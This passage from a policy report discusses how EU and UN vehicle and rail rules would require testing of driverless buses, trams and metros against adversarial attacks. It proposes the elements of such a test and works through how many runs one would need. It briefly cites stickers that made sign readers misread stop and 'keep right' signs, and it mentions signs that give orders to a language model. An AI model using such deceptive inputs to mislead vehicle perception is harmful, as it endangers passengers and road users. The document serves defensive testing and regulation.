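But most of the Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles and trains, because the EU's laws on vehicle approval and railway interoperability keep their own procedures. When the Commission adopts new detailed rules under these laws for AI that serves a safety function, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. A bus manufacturer will therefore have to make its AI resist adversarial inputs only once the Commission writes that duty into the vehicle rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (JRC, 2022), published when the Act was still a proposal, concluded that vehicle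 regulations would probably have to change so that authorities could assess the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI before deployment.

The AI Act applies less directly to trams and metros, because it works through EU railway law and the railway interoperability directive excludes them. Their approval depends mainly on national law. The new UN regulation does not cover trams either, although they are the rail vehicles most exposed to street attacks.

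### What would a real test contain?

Testing for attacks differs from testing for fog because an attacker chooses the worst case. The requirement becomes

lowest score over all patterns the attacker could use ≥ threshold.

Testers can try only some of the possible attack patterns, so the lowest score they find is an optimistic estimate of the system's worst-case performance. For the result to be useful, they have to report how thoroughly they searched.

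| Element | What the test must state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether testers may use the network itself, a similar one or only the vehicle's reactions | Testers without access can miss weaknesses that a leaked copy would expose |
| Conditions | Distances, speeds, angles and light, up to the last point where the vehicle can still stop | Many attacks work only close up or in dim light |
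| Comparison | Results with a plain object in place of the pattern | The vehicle may make some errors anyway |
| Outcome | Whether the moving vehicle stopped in time, braked needlessly or left its lane | Many recognition errors do not change what a vehicle does |
| Pass mark | The highest acceptable failure rate and the number of runs | A few successful runs prove little |

The pass mark largely determines how much testing is needed. Suppose a city wants to be 95% confident that deceptive patterns make its driverless buses drive past a stop sign without stopping in fewer than 1% of attempts. By the rule of thumb used earlier for crashes, it needs about 300 runs without a failure. If the testers use ten patterns for 30 runs each, the result holds only for the ten taken together, and any one of them could still succeed up to 10% of the time. Testing each pattern 300 times takes 3,000 runs,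 or 250 hours at five minutes a run. Simulation could replace most of these runs if enough track runs confirm that the simulated camera behaves like the real one.

None of the regimes described here appears to require a test with all these elements. Regulation 155 requires tests of security measures but leaves the content of those tests largely to the manufacturer. The new UN regulation relies mainly on the safety case, and the railway example shows how an argument in a safety case can take the place of a test.

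### Should such tests be compulsory?

The best reason to require these tests is that outsiders can't run them. Results from one vehicle are a poor guide to another, as the Irvine tests on production cars showed, and only the manufacturer has full access to its network. Without a requirement, a city buying fifty driverless buses can't easily compare how well each bidder's vehicles resist attack, because no bidder has to measure it.

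The European advice also recommends testing. In the JRC's experiment, a sticker made a sign reader mistake a stop sign for an end-of-speed-limit sign. Dede and colleagues report a sticker-like change that made a sign reader mistake "keep right" for "priority road", and a digital attack that made one report more than 100 signs with high confidence. They recommend checking the security of models and data throughout a system's life, because updates and new data can change its behaviour. They also recommend planning how to handle incidents and practising those plans.

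A fixed list of attacks would make a poor legal test. Manufacturers would train their networks on the listed patterns, which could leave them more vulnerable to others. Attackers would know which patterns to avoid and could design attacks to get around the known defences. A list written in 2019 would also have missed signs that give orders to a language model. An operator certified against such a list could believe its buses were safe from untested attacks.

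These objections apply more to the list than to the duty to test. A rule could require the safety case for every vehicle that relies on cameras to include an attack by independent testers who have access to the network and choose their own methods. A small public set of patterns would let buyers compare vehicles. The authority could see the other results in confidence, so that attackers could not use them as instructions. The new UN regulation seems to allow this, since it already relies on the safety case.

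Updates would be the hardest part to enforce. If a manufacturer changed its network every month, repeating the full 250 hours each time would occupy a test track for about a third of the year. A shorter test after each update, with a full one after any major change, would take far less time but could miss a weakness that a small update introduced.

The duty would also have to depend on the vehicle. An automated metro whose safety functions don't use cameras would need no such test. The duty should apply early to street trams and driverless buses, because they carry standing passengers through places where anyone can put up a sign.
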